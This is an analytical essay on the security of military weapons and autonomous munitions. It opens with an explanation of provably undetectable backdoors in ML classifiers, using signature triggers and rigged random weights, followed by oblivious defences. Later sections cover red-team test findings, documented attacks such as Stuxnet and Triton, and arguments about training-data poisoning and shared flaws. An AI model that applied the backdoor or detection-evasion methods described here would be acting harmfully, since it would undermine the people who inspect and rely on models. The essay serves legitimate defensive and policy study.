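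In the first, the observer can send the model any inputs and see its answers, but can't look inside. The attacker starts with any classifier and adds a check for a digital signature. The check treats the rough content of an input as a message and the least significant digits of its numbers as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. To find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, the observer would have to forge a signature, so the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one.

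Someone who could look inside the model might notice the signature check. This trigger would also work poorly through a camera, because the attacker has to control the exact values of many pixels and can't do that with paint on a roof. It would work much better in a model that receives digital data, such as one that reads radio messages.

In the second construction, the observer may see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model called random Fourier features. Such a model calculates many random weighted sums of its input and takes the cosine of each. Training only determines how to combine the cosines, and the sign of the result gives the label. The attacker follows the training procedure honestly but chooses the random weights himself, in a way that hides a secret pattern *s*. Adding *s* to any input shifts every sum by almost exactly half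 a period, apart from whole periods, which make no difference. Since

cos(2π(*z* + ½)) = −cos(2π*z*)

every cosine changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

An observer who doesn't know *s* sees weights that look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving a version of learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and that some new encryption standards depend on. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks that recognise vehicles, and a buyer who could ensure that the random numbers were really random would defeat this attack. The theorem does rule out a general scanner that could certify any model as clean.

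Two of the four researchers later offered a partial answer with Shafer and Vafa. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding out whether it exists. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function *L* of the input, and the model gives *L*(*x*) for nearly all inputs but something else when *x* contains the trigger. The user picks a random *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The random numbers hide the trigger, so both answers are probably correct, and

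*L*(*x* + *r*) − *L*(*r*) = *L*(*x*)

The method relies on the correct answers following a regular pattern and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It also works for polynomials and some other regular functions. An engineer might use it for a model that converts a sensor reading into a height, if the true relationship is close to a straight line. It wouldn't help with the munition's camera, because a picture of a truck no longer shows a truck once random numbers are added to every pixel, and labels can't be subtracted from one another.

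## What weapon tests and recorded attacks show

Public evidence about the security of real weapons comes from red teams, who attack a weapon with its owner's permission, and from a few attacks by enemies. Most of the red-team evidence is American, probably because the Pentagon has to report to Congress and publishes part of what it reports.

### What testers found from 2012 to 2017

For its 2018 review, GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests on weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had mission-critical vulnerabilities, meaning an enemy could use them to stop the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live. One team made users' screens display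 a message telling them to insert two quarters to continue, and another copied 100 gigabytes of data.

The testers used fairly simple methods. Several teams got past security controls with free software or information from the internet, and one guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A password that weak protects against hardly anyone, though a Pentagon test official made the fair point to GAO that the time taken to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months on it.

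Many of the flaws were already known. An earlier assessment of one system had listed 20 vulnerabilities, and the programme had corrected only one of them by the next test. The test team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but had not put it in place, which they attributed to contractor error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had found.

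Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". One intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a system to disable it briefly, the operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. In several tests, nobody read the system logs that had recorded the intrusion.

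Noticing the attack did not always help. In one test, the operators tried to block the team, which easily got around the block. In another, they needed outside help to restore the system.

### What those tests left out

GAO's findings are now old, and people sometimes quote them too broadly. The auditors interviewed officials from nine deliberately chosen programme offices, so those officials' opinions cannot be generalised to all programmes. The finding about nearly all tested systems covers a wider group, but GAO did not name the weapons, and each example comes from a single weapon. The programmes may also have fixed some flaws before the weapons reached soldiers. The review therefore doesn't show that two people could take over any American weapon in a day.

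Other limits suggest that the tests missed many vulnerabilities. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. In at least one case, testers were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it. Some tests used simulated connections to other systems. The tests generally did not target industrial control systems, and none that GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

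Teams with so little time look for the easiest way in. If a red team guessed the password to the example munition's update server on the first morning, it would have little reason to spend the rest of the week on the camera's built-in software. The GAO findings are therefore strong evidence of open weaknesses, such as poor passwords and missing encryption, but are almost no use for estimating how many backdoors the same weapons contained.

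Some programme officials called the tests unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that this makes up for the test team having less time and money than an enemy could spend. The officials' objection carries less weight for attacks that did not depend on secret design documents, such as those that used a default password the testers had looked up.

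### The Pentagon's results for 2025

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, assesses whether 12 systems could withstand the threats they would face in combat. It rates six as survivable, two as partially survivable and four as not survivable. The six shortfalls were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) as survivable. The rise to six of 12 is compatible with real progress but doesn't establish it, because 12 systems are very few. If the true share were still 30 percent, six or more out of 12 would pass by chance in about one year out of eight. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability includes threats other than cyberattacks.

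Another sign of progress is that red teams now find it harder to break into military networks and stay there. The finding comes from DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program, which ran more than 70 assessments during the year, many of them in military exercises. Better defences are one likely reason. A shortage of people or up-to-date tools on the red teams could also explain the difficulty, and DOT&E wants more resources for them.

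The assessors also tested physical security in nine missions, in which teams tried to get into military facilities. At multiple sites, the teams found weaknesses that gave them a way into the computers. On Navy ships, crews reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E welcomed the increase, which it attributed to better procedures and to defenders placed with the crews. Anyone looking only at the number of reported incidents would have mistaken this improvement for a growing problem.

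An air gap does not stop radio attacks. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio critically disrupted missions. In 2025 the assessors worked with the Air Force on transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft by radio, and how attackers could exploit them.

Some systems have no test results. DOT&E reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers that year. It also recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of the "software factories" where developers build and update programs, which is where SolarWinds-style backdoors get in. DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems that US Cyber Command uses to run its own operations would keep working under attack.

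According to DOT&E, testers carried out only three of the nine cyber test events scheduled for the F-35 fighter in fiscal 2025, mainly because the test team had lost many of its people. Funding priorities also limited the tests. The team could use only permanently grounded aircraft, which developers also needed for software work, so testers had to avoid attacks that might disrupt the aircraft. The programme has fixed many earlier cyber deficiencies, but testers found new ones during the three events.

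The F-35 team finished a report on a less obvious risk, the supply chain through which firms refurbish the aircraft's replaceable electronic units. Other people handle a unit while it is out for repair, and it then returns to a combat aircraft. DOT&E has not published the findings.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and drop functions that the law does not require. Its authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

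GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects of the staff losses. The remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and said this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stopped contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Losing most of their colleagues may have influenced the staff's views, but GAO similarly concluded that the depth and breadth of oversight had decreased.

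The cuts to the cyber assessors were less lasting. Their authorised positions fell from ten to five in June 2025 but had risen to nine by January 2026. Air warfare positions fell from 14 to four and had recovered only to six.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year. The office says it reviewed the list against criteria such as cost and importance, removed some programmes and combined others. The service that owns a weapon may still test it after it leaves the list, but Congress no longer gets an independent opinion of the result.

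A growing number of weapons are also acquired through the faster "middle tier" pathway, which is meant to take no more than five years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that this pathway is outside DOT&E's formal mandate. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the military could use the pathway to avoid certain tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on 23 of the most expensive such programmes at 49 billion dollars or more, and found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the pathway with immature technology. The assessment does not measure the programmes' cybersecurity, but an outside tester would probably find the most vulnerabilities in new technology developed on a short schedule.

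Congress had asked DOT&E to report how the reorganisation affected its testing. According to Military Times, DOT&E missed the deadline and had still not delivered the report in May 2026. If fewer vulnerabilities are published over the next few years, it could be because weapons have improved or because fewer people are looking for flaws.

### The Army's NGC2 prototype

Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system to connect the Army's soldiers, sensors and commanders. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote a memo warning about an early prototype. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli found critical deficiencies in the prototype's fundamental security controls, processes and governance.

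Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) made the memo widely known. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as very high risk because an adversary was likely to be able to gain "persistent undetectable access". According to press accounts of the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log their actions. ExecutiveGov reports that he also criticised a rush to add capabilities without actual oversight.

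Anduril replied that the report reflected "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The Army also said it had mitigated the risks.

These statements don't necessarily contradict the memo. Chiulli assessed the whole prototype, including other companies' applications, while Palantir spoke only about its own part. A prototype can also improve quickly. The memo is evidence of dangerous weaknesses in September 2025, but it does not report that any adversary had used them.

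Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026, cybersecurity teams were scanning new NGC2 software continuously, and every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use. Army Cyber Command also assessed the system's defences during tests. These measures address the faults that Chiulli described, but the accounts come from the officials responsible for the system, and no outside test results are public. Code scans would also do little against a backdoor that looks like a bug.

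### Grading the recorded attacks

Tests show what friendly attackers can do in a limited time. Evidence about what enemies have done is much patchier, and a single case can combine a certain event with a doubtful explanation. The grades below apply these standards:

- *Documented*: independent investigators examined the code or equipment, or a party admitted something that did not suit it.
- *Alleged*: a participant or an identifiable source makes the claim, but outsiders cannot check the central part.
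- *Doubtful*: the claim rests on anonymous sources or speculation, or a simpler explanation fits as well.

| Case | Grade | Hidden flaw or open weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Documented; extent of the damage estimated | Hidden flaws |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Documented | Both |
| Predator video, Iraq, 2008–2009 | Documented | Open: no encryption |
| RQ-170 drone, Iran, 2011 | Capture documented; electronic hijacking alleged | Probably open, if the claim is true |
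| Syrian radar, 2007 | Air raid documented; disabling through a hidden flaw doubtful | Unknown |
| Pagers and radios, Lebanon, 2024 | Documented | Hidden, planted in the hardware |
| Ukrainian artillery app, 2014–2016 | Malicious app documented; large battlefield losses doubtful | Hidden, planted in a copied app |
| Viasat satellite network, 2022 | Documented | Open: badly configured remote access |

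### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. A Belarusian security company discovered it in 2010. Researchers at the security company Symantec and the German engineer Ralph Langner then analyzed its code, so its workings are better known than those of almost any other attack on physical equipment.

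The plant's control computers had no direct internet connection, but the worm could spread on USB sticks. It used four Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not fixed, and stolen signing keys made parts of it look like genuine drivers. A security magazine had published one of the four in 2009, apparently without Microsoft noticing.

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but harmed hardly any of them. It looked for Siemens controllers connected to particular motor drives running at particular speeds, and stayed inactive elsewhere. At Natanz the drives normally ran the centrifuges at about 1,064 cycles a second. The worm raised this to 1,410 for 15 minutes, waited about four weeks, and then slowed the machines almost to a stop. It also changed the software that engineers used to read the controller's program, so they saw the original instructions. An earlier version, which interfered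 with valves instead, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators during the attack.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Inspectors' counts support that number, but these machines often broke anyway, so nobody outside Iran knows how many the Stuxnet worm destroyed. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems with some centrifuges. American journalists have attributed the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

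Stuxnet's target at Natanz was an industrial plant, which differs from a missile, but the attack demonstrates every step an attack on a weapon would need: crossing an air gap, recognising the right machine, waiting, causing physical damage and hiding it from the operators. The attackers must have known the plant in great detail. A state that wanted to do the same to a missile would need similar knowledge of its parts, and perhaps a few missiles to practise on.

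### Triton

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Other systems run the plant, while the safety controllers monitor pressures and temperatures and shut equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. An attacker who disabled the controllers could cause an accident they would normally prevent.

The plant used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric, each with three processors that check one another. This design protects well against a random fault in one processor, but the attackers installed the same malicious program on all three. The program used a vulnerability unknown to Schneider to gain full access to the controller's memory. The attackers also benefited from a visible weakness, because a physical key on the controllers was in the position that allows program changes. The attack would probably have failed if the key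 had been in its normal position.

The attack came to light because the plant shut down in June and again in August. Engineers apparently treated the June shutdown as an ordinary equipment fault. In August, the processors detected a mismatch between their copies of the program and switched to a safe state. If the attackers had made no mistake, the controllers might have kept running with the malicious program inside them.

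FireEye published its analysis in December 2017 and later linked the operation to a Russian government research institute. The United States imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020 and charged one of its employees. Nobody was hurt. Investigators did not recover a program that would have caused an explosion or a gas leak, so the attackers' final aim can only be inferred, though it is hard to think of a harmless reason to tamper with a safety system.

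### Predator video and the captured RQ-170

In the best-documented case involving an actual weapon system, militants in Iraq intercepted video from American Predator drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that American forces had found recordings of the video on militants' laptops. The militants did not need a hidden flaw, because the drones sent the video without encryption and a program that cost about $26 could receive it. Defence officials confirmed the problem and said there was no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone.

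The Pentagon had known about the missing encryption since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Adding encryption to the existing fleet took years. In 2012 Wired reported that at most half of the Predator and larger Reaper drones fully encrypted their transmissions. Someone who can watch the video learns which houses and roads the drone's operators are interested in, even without controlling the aircraft.

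In December 2011 Iran displayed an RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone, almost intact. The United States confirmed that it had lost one and asked for it back. Iranian officials said they had brought it down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account. He said that Iran jammed the drone's radio link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent false satellite-navigation signals until it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base. Researchers from the University of Texas showed that the principle is sound in a 2012 test, when they used false civilian GPS signals to mislead a small helicopter drone.

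The RQ-170 is a harder target, because American military receivers can use encrypted signals that an enemy cannot forge without the key. Iran could have jammed those signals in the hope that the drone would fall back on civilian ones, or recorded genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. But a military drone should also have motion sensors that would reveal a large, sudden change of position as false. No flight data or independent examination is public. The aircraft was intact, which fits a controlled landing but may also fit a lost link and a glide down after a fault.

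### Syrian radar and the Lebanese pagers

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that American officials and, later, international inspectors identified as very likely a nuclear reactor. Syrian air defences did not stop the aircraft. Israel officially acknowledged the raid in 2018 but has not published a technical account of how its aircraft got past the radar.

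Aviation Week reported soon afterwards that the Israelis might have broken into the air-defence network and manipulated what its operators saw. In 2008 IEEE Spectrum repeated speculation about a "kill switch" in the radar's chips, but nobody has produced a chip, any code or a named witness to support this. Aviation Week also reported jamming and a bomb attack on a radar site near the Turkish border, which could explain much of the radar's failure without a hidden flaw. An intrusion into the network remains possible, but this case should not count as evidence that anyone has used a backdoor in a weapon.

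In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon on one day, and hand-held radios exploded the next. The explosions killed about 40 people, including children, and injured thousands. Israeli operatives had put explosives into the batteries and sold the devices through companies that appeared legitimate. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged responsibility.

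The pagers had worked normally for months until a message triggered them, and according to Reuters the battery design made the explosive very hard to see on an X-ray. The attack shows that a state can plant triggered devices in military equipment on a large scale, and that a suspicious buyer with its own security service can miss them. However, it depended more on altered hardware than on a software flaw, and a pager is not a weapon.

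### Cases from the war in Ukraine

A Ukrainian officer had written a phone app that helped gunners aim the D-30 howitzer. In December 2016 CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had spread a copy of the app with a backdoor that could collect messages and some location data. CrowdStrike suggested that the backdoor had helped Russian forces find the guns, and said that Ukraine had lost 80 percent of its D-30s.

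The malicious app existed, but CrowdStrike's original figure for howitzer losses was wrong. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose data CrowdStrike had relied on indirectly, rejected the company's interpretation, and in 2017 CrowdStrike cut the figure to between 15 and 20 percent. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that the app had caused the losses. The backdoor may have led to the destruction of some howitzers, but no one has shown that it did.

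On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which the Ukrainian military also used. They got in through a badly configured remote-access device and then sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote important data. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia. A senior Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had mainly used other links and kept the satellite modems in reserve.

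Cheap drones have brought back the Predator problem on a much larger scale. Many attack drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine send unencrypted analogue video, which the other side can watch with a simple receiver. Drones from the Chinese company DJI broadcast their own position and the operator's, and researchers in Germany showed in 2023 that this broadcast was not encrypted. Ukraine had complained that Russian forces used it to locate drone operators. How many operators have been killed as a result is unknown.

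Claims about malicious drone software are harder to assess. In 2025 Russian sources said that some captured Ukrainian drones carried programs that damaged the computer of anyone who tried to examine or reuse the drones. The same year, the developers of modified software for Russian military drones reported that hackers had broken into the servers that distributed it, but said that the software itself was unaffected. Hackers could use such a server to send malicious code to military drones, as the SolarWinds hackers did to that company's customers through software updates. The developers would have good reason to play down such an attack.

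Jamming has probably done more damage than all of these. In 2024 the American analyst Daniel Patt told Congress that the success rate of a GPS-guided artillery shell in Ukraine had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent after about six weeks, as Russian forces adapted. Jammers exploit a well-known weakness of satellite signals, which are very faint when they reach the ground.

### How far secrecy explains the thin record

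The public record seems to contain no firmly documented case of an enemy using a hidden software flaw to disable or seize a purpose-built weapon in combat. Secrecy could easily explain this. A government whose missiles failed would have reason to hide it to avoid encouraging its enemies, and an attacker who kept quiet could use the same flaw again. Victims may also not know they were attacked. In a test GAO described, the operators mistook a red team's attack for a normal crash.

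The known cases were also discovered partly by accident. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, and Triton shut down the plant it was meant to endanger. A similar attack on a weapon might go undiscovered, because the only evidence could be wreckage on the seabed.

Secrecy can hide only so many attacks, though. Suppose each successful attack of this kind has a fixed chance *q* of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. The calculation used earlier for failure-free test flights then gives the largest number of attacks that is still reasonably compatible with an empty record:

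| Chance that an attack becomes public | Largest number compatible with an empty record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Nobody knows *q*, and it surely varies. A few quiet tests of a capability could easily stay secret. A campaign that disabled hundreds of weapons in Ukraine would be harder to hide because soldiers on both sides film the fighting, engineers take captured equipment apart, and each government likes to publicise the other's failures. Leaks have also exposed some of the most closely guarded American hacking tools.

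The other main reason is probably that a hidden flaw takes months to find or years to plant, and the attacker may lose it after one use. A jammer works against many weapons at once and can be used again the next day. An army will presumably save a hidden flaw for a target it cannot reach by easier means, or for the first hours of a major war. The small number of recorded cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent, large-scale use so far, but weak evidence about how many flaws states hold in reserve.

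## What autonomy changes

Suppose a hidden flaw makes the munition's recognition model label one of the army's own trucks as a radar vehicle. If an operator has to approve the attack, he may recognize the truck on the video and refuse, but if the munition is searching by itself, it dives at the truck without anyone checking the target.

Scharre (2016) based an argument about safety on this difference in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Most autonomous weapons were still hypothetical at the time. He set law and ethics aside, assumed that the weapon works properly under most conditions, and asked what happens when it doesn't. He argued from three premises: complex systems fail in unforeseen ways, an autonomous weapon can do more damage before a person intervenes, and identical weapons share the same flaws.

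### Failures that nobody foresaw

Scharre takes the first premise from Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents. Perrow called accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving people little time to react.

His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Somebody had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

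Weapons can fail in equally odd ways. According to Scharre, eight F-22 fighters lost the use of all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

"Inevitable" is a strong word for such accidents, and Scharre himself gives a counterexample. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Good organisations can evidently make accidents very rare. Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could all maintain that standard for autonomous weapons, which seems right.

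Rare failures also add up if a weapon has many chances to fail. If a weapon had a one in 10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it encountered, a million encounters would produce about 100 attacks. That number of encounters is realistic, since a Pentagon panel estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Damage before somebody intervenes

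Scharre calls the harm that a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it its damage potential. This depends on the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the speed of the attacks, the area the weapon can reach, and the time until somebody can stop it. He compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars:

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time in the air | Wrong attacks before a person can step in |
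|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | To fire at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One, close to where the operator aimed |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | To search an area | Over 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in the area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | To attack each target | Many hours | One per approval |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | To send it out | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

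Like the Harpy, the example munition can attack only once, so a faulty unit can hit only one wrong target and the danger depends on how many are in the air. Suppose the army launches two a minute and needs 20 minutes to understand the first report of an attack on its own trucks. By then it has launched 40 more. Operators with a working radio link could abort those attacks. Without a link, the army can stop launching but cannot recall the munitions already in the air.

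The comparison assumes that the flaw leaves the approval step intact. That step is also software, and a backdoor that skipped it would let the drone that requires approval do as much damage as the one that doesn't. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore protects best when something outside the suspect software enforces the requirement.

### One flaw in every unit

The army's 1,000 munitions run identical software. Suppose each has a probability of 0.001 of failing in an operation. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the chance that all fail is 0.001¹⁰⁰⁰. If instead one shared flaw makes them all fail together with probability 0.001, the average stays the same and almost everything else changes:

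| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

An army can plan for independent failures by launching a few spare munitions, but spares don't help when every munition has the same flaw.

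Real fleets have both independent and shared failures, but even a small chance of a shared failure accounts for most of the risk of losing the whole fleet. If only 1 percent of each munition's failure probability came from a shared flaw, the chance of losing the whole fleet would still be about one in 100,000. A buyer who looked only at the average failure rate would miss this risk.

A shared flaw also gives less warning. In 100 operations with 1,000 munitions each, about 100 munitions would fail if failures were independent, enough for engineers to study and correct. With the shared flaw, there is a 90 percent chance that no munition would fail in any of the 100 operations, which would give the army good reason to trust the weapon.

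These figures describe accidents. As with the aircraft's two height sensors, they don't apply if an enemy can choose when to activate the flaw.

Weapons with human operators also share flaws, such as the clock error in the Patriot, but Scharre argues that people rarely fail in the same way at the same moment. Thousands of operators are very unlikely to all approve an attack on a friendly truck at once, though one of them might. Autonomy removes this variation between operators from the last step before an attack.

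### Vulnerabilities particular to autonomous weapons

Vignard's paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research lists cyber vulnerabilities that are unique to autonomous weapons or especially serious in them. Some of these, such as deceived sensors, poisoned training data and outputs that nobody can fully explain, affect any weapon that uses a recognition model. Autonomy does not create them, though they would matter less if an operator checked each output.

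Some risks come from the lack of an operator. If a weapon is out of contact, its owner cannot tell whether it is still working correctly or an enemy has compromised it. A weapon that stays out for a long time also gives an enemy longer to find and exploit a flaw, and the owner may be unable to send a patch, recall the weapon or shut it down. These risks hardly matter for a munition that flies for two hours, but they could matter a great deal for an underwater drone that patrols for months, which an enemy might catch, examine and release.

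Vignard's least obvious point is that operators who get used to clever but unexpected behaviour lose one of their warning signs that something is wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against a human champion that experts called "non-human" but that turned out to be good. If a munition suddenly turned away from the road it was searching, an experienced operator might assume that it had detected something he had missed.

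Vignard also writes that if one of an army's own weapons attacked friendly forces, the army might have to ground every weapon of that type until investigators knew whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an enemy. An enemy could therefore take a whole class of weapons out of a war by causing a few such attacks.

### Weapons turned on their makers

Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues more broadly that an enemy can subvert autonomous weapons. He defines subversion as exploiting flaws in a system of rules so that the system harms its owner. *Subverting Skynet* (2022) identifies three ways to do it: changing the algorithm during design, poisoning the training data, and altering the physical objects to which the weapon responds. An enemy could use these methods to degrade or disable autonomous weapons, or to turn the weapons against their makers.

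All three depend on methods that researchers have already demonstrated on ordinary models. The new part of the argument is its advice to armies. Maschmeyer finds no technical fix available and proposes two strategic remedies, which are to use counterintelligence to catch the people who plant flaws and to keep enough forces under human control to defeat the autonomous ones if they go wrong.

Both remedies sacrifice much of what autonomy was meant to provide. If an army must always be able to destroy its own autonomous weapons, it can't use them to replace most of its crewed forces, and every increase in the autonomous fleet requires more people to guard against it. Maschmeyer concludes that the difficulties of deploying such weapons currently outweigh the opportunities. That conclusion depends on the opponent, because an army has much more to fear from subversion when it faces a major intelligence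 service than when it faces a militia with rifles, although a more capable ally might help the militia.

### A weapon without a radio link

A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that they are harder to attack, because a weapon that needs no radio link has a smaller attack surface. For instance, the command that DARPA's red team used to take over the quadcopter would have had no effect if the quadcopter had not been receiving radio commands.

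Scharre accepts that cutting the link to operators removes one route of attack, but he calls it "a strange choice" as a defence against hacking. Malicious code can still get in during maintenance, and the owner gives up the chance to regain control. Suppose cutting the link halves the chance that an enemy compromises the fleet, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Suppose also that after a compromise, operators with a link stop the munitions after ten wrong attacks, while without one there are 200. Cutting the link would still raise the expected number of wrong attacks from 0.2 to 2.

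The result changes if the attacker can also use the link to lock out the operators. A successful compromise would then cause 200 wrong attacks with or without the link, so cutting the link would halve the expected number, from 4 to 2. The link is worth having only if the operators can still stop the weapon after it is compromised. Existing automatic defences on ships and bases have an advantage because their crews are connected to them by cable and can physically switch them off.

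The enemy may also cut the link by jamming it. Scharre describes three ways to program a weapon to respond. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited force to defend itself. A fail-deadly weapon chooses new targets. Anyone with a strong enough jammer can decide when the operators lose control of a fail-deadly weapon, and could jam the link while showing a trigger to the weapon's camera.

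The reply holds against an outsider who can reach the weapon only by radio, but not against a flaw that was already in the weapon at launch. Those flaws are the most likely to be in the whole fleet.

### Operators who are deceived

Human operators also make mistakes, and software can mislead them. On 24 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed its crew. The computer had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed. A person had to approve the shot and did. Army researchers blamed automation bias, an uncritical trust in the machine's output.

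After that, crews kept their batteries on standby. On 2 April a battery showed an incoming missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These two cases were among the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

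Scharre answers that people still limited the damage, because they could halt the system after each mistake. He thinks a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down many more aircraft. No one can check that, but the cause of the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred among 41,000 coalition flights.

How much an operator helps depends on what he can see. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were using a missile's camera to guide it towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. He could do this because he had the picture as well as the coordinates from headquarters.

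Suppose a flaw makes all 1,000 munitions pick a wrong target, and each operator independently rejects 90 percent of wrong targets. About 100 attacks then go ahead. But if the operators see only the label "radar vehicle, 0.94", they all have the same false information. The variety in human judgment that Scharre relies on then disappears, and nearly all 1,000 attacks could go ahead. Vignard warns that software used only to sort sensor data for analysts can also be manipulated, so a person can approve every attack and still be choosing among targets that an enemy selected.

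This reply therefore weakens the case for any arrangement in which an operator just presses a button, but not for one in which the operator has independent information and enough time to use it.

### Subversion is slow and hard to control

A serious objection to Maschmeyer's warning comes from his own paper, *The Subversive Trilemma*, which argues that covert operations against computers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effect. Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's power over the system and over the effects caused through it. An attacker who gains in one usually loses in the others. Maschmeyer tested this on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and found that the trade-off limited their strategic value.

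Healey (2022) objects that the theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that these operations have limited value. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that they tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A commentary in War on the Rocks disputes how far technology causes the slowness. It blames the organisation of US Cyber Command, which inherited a patient way of working from the NSA, and claims that operations which now take weeks or months could contribute within hours in a crisis. If so, at least some of the slowness could disappear.

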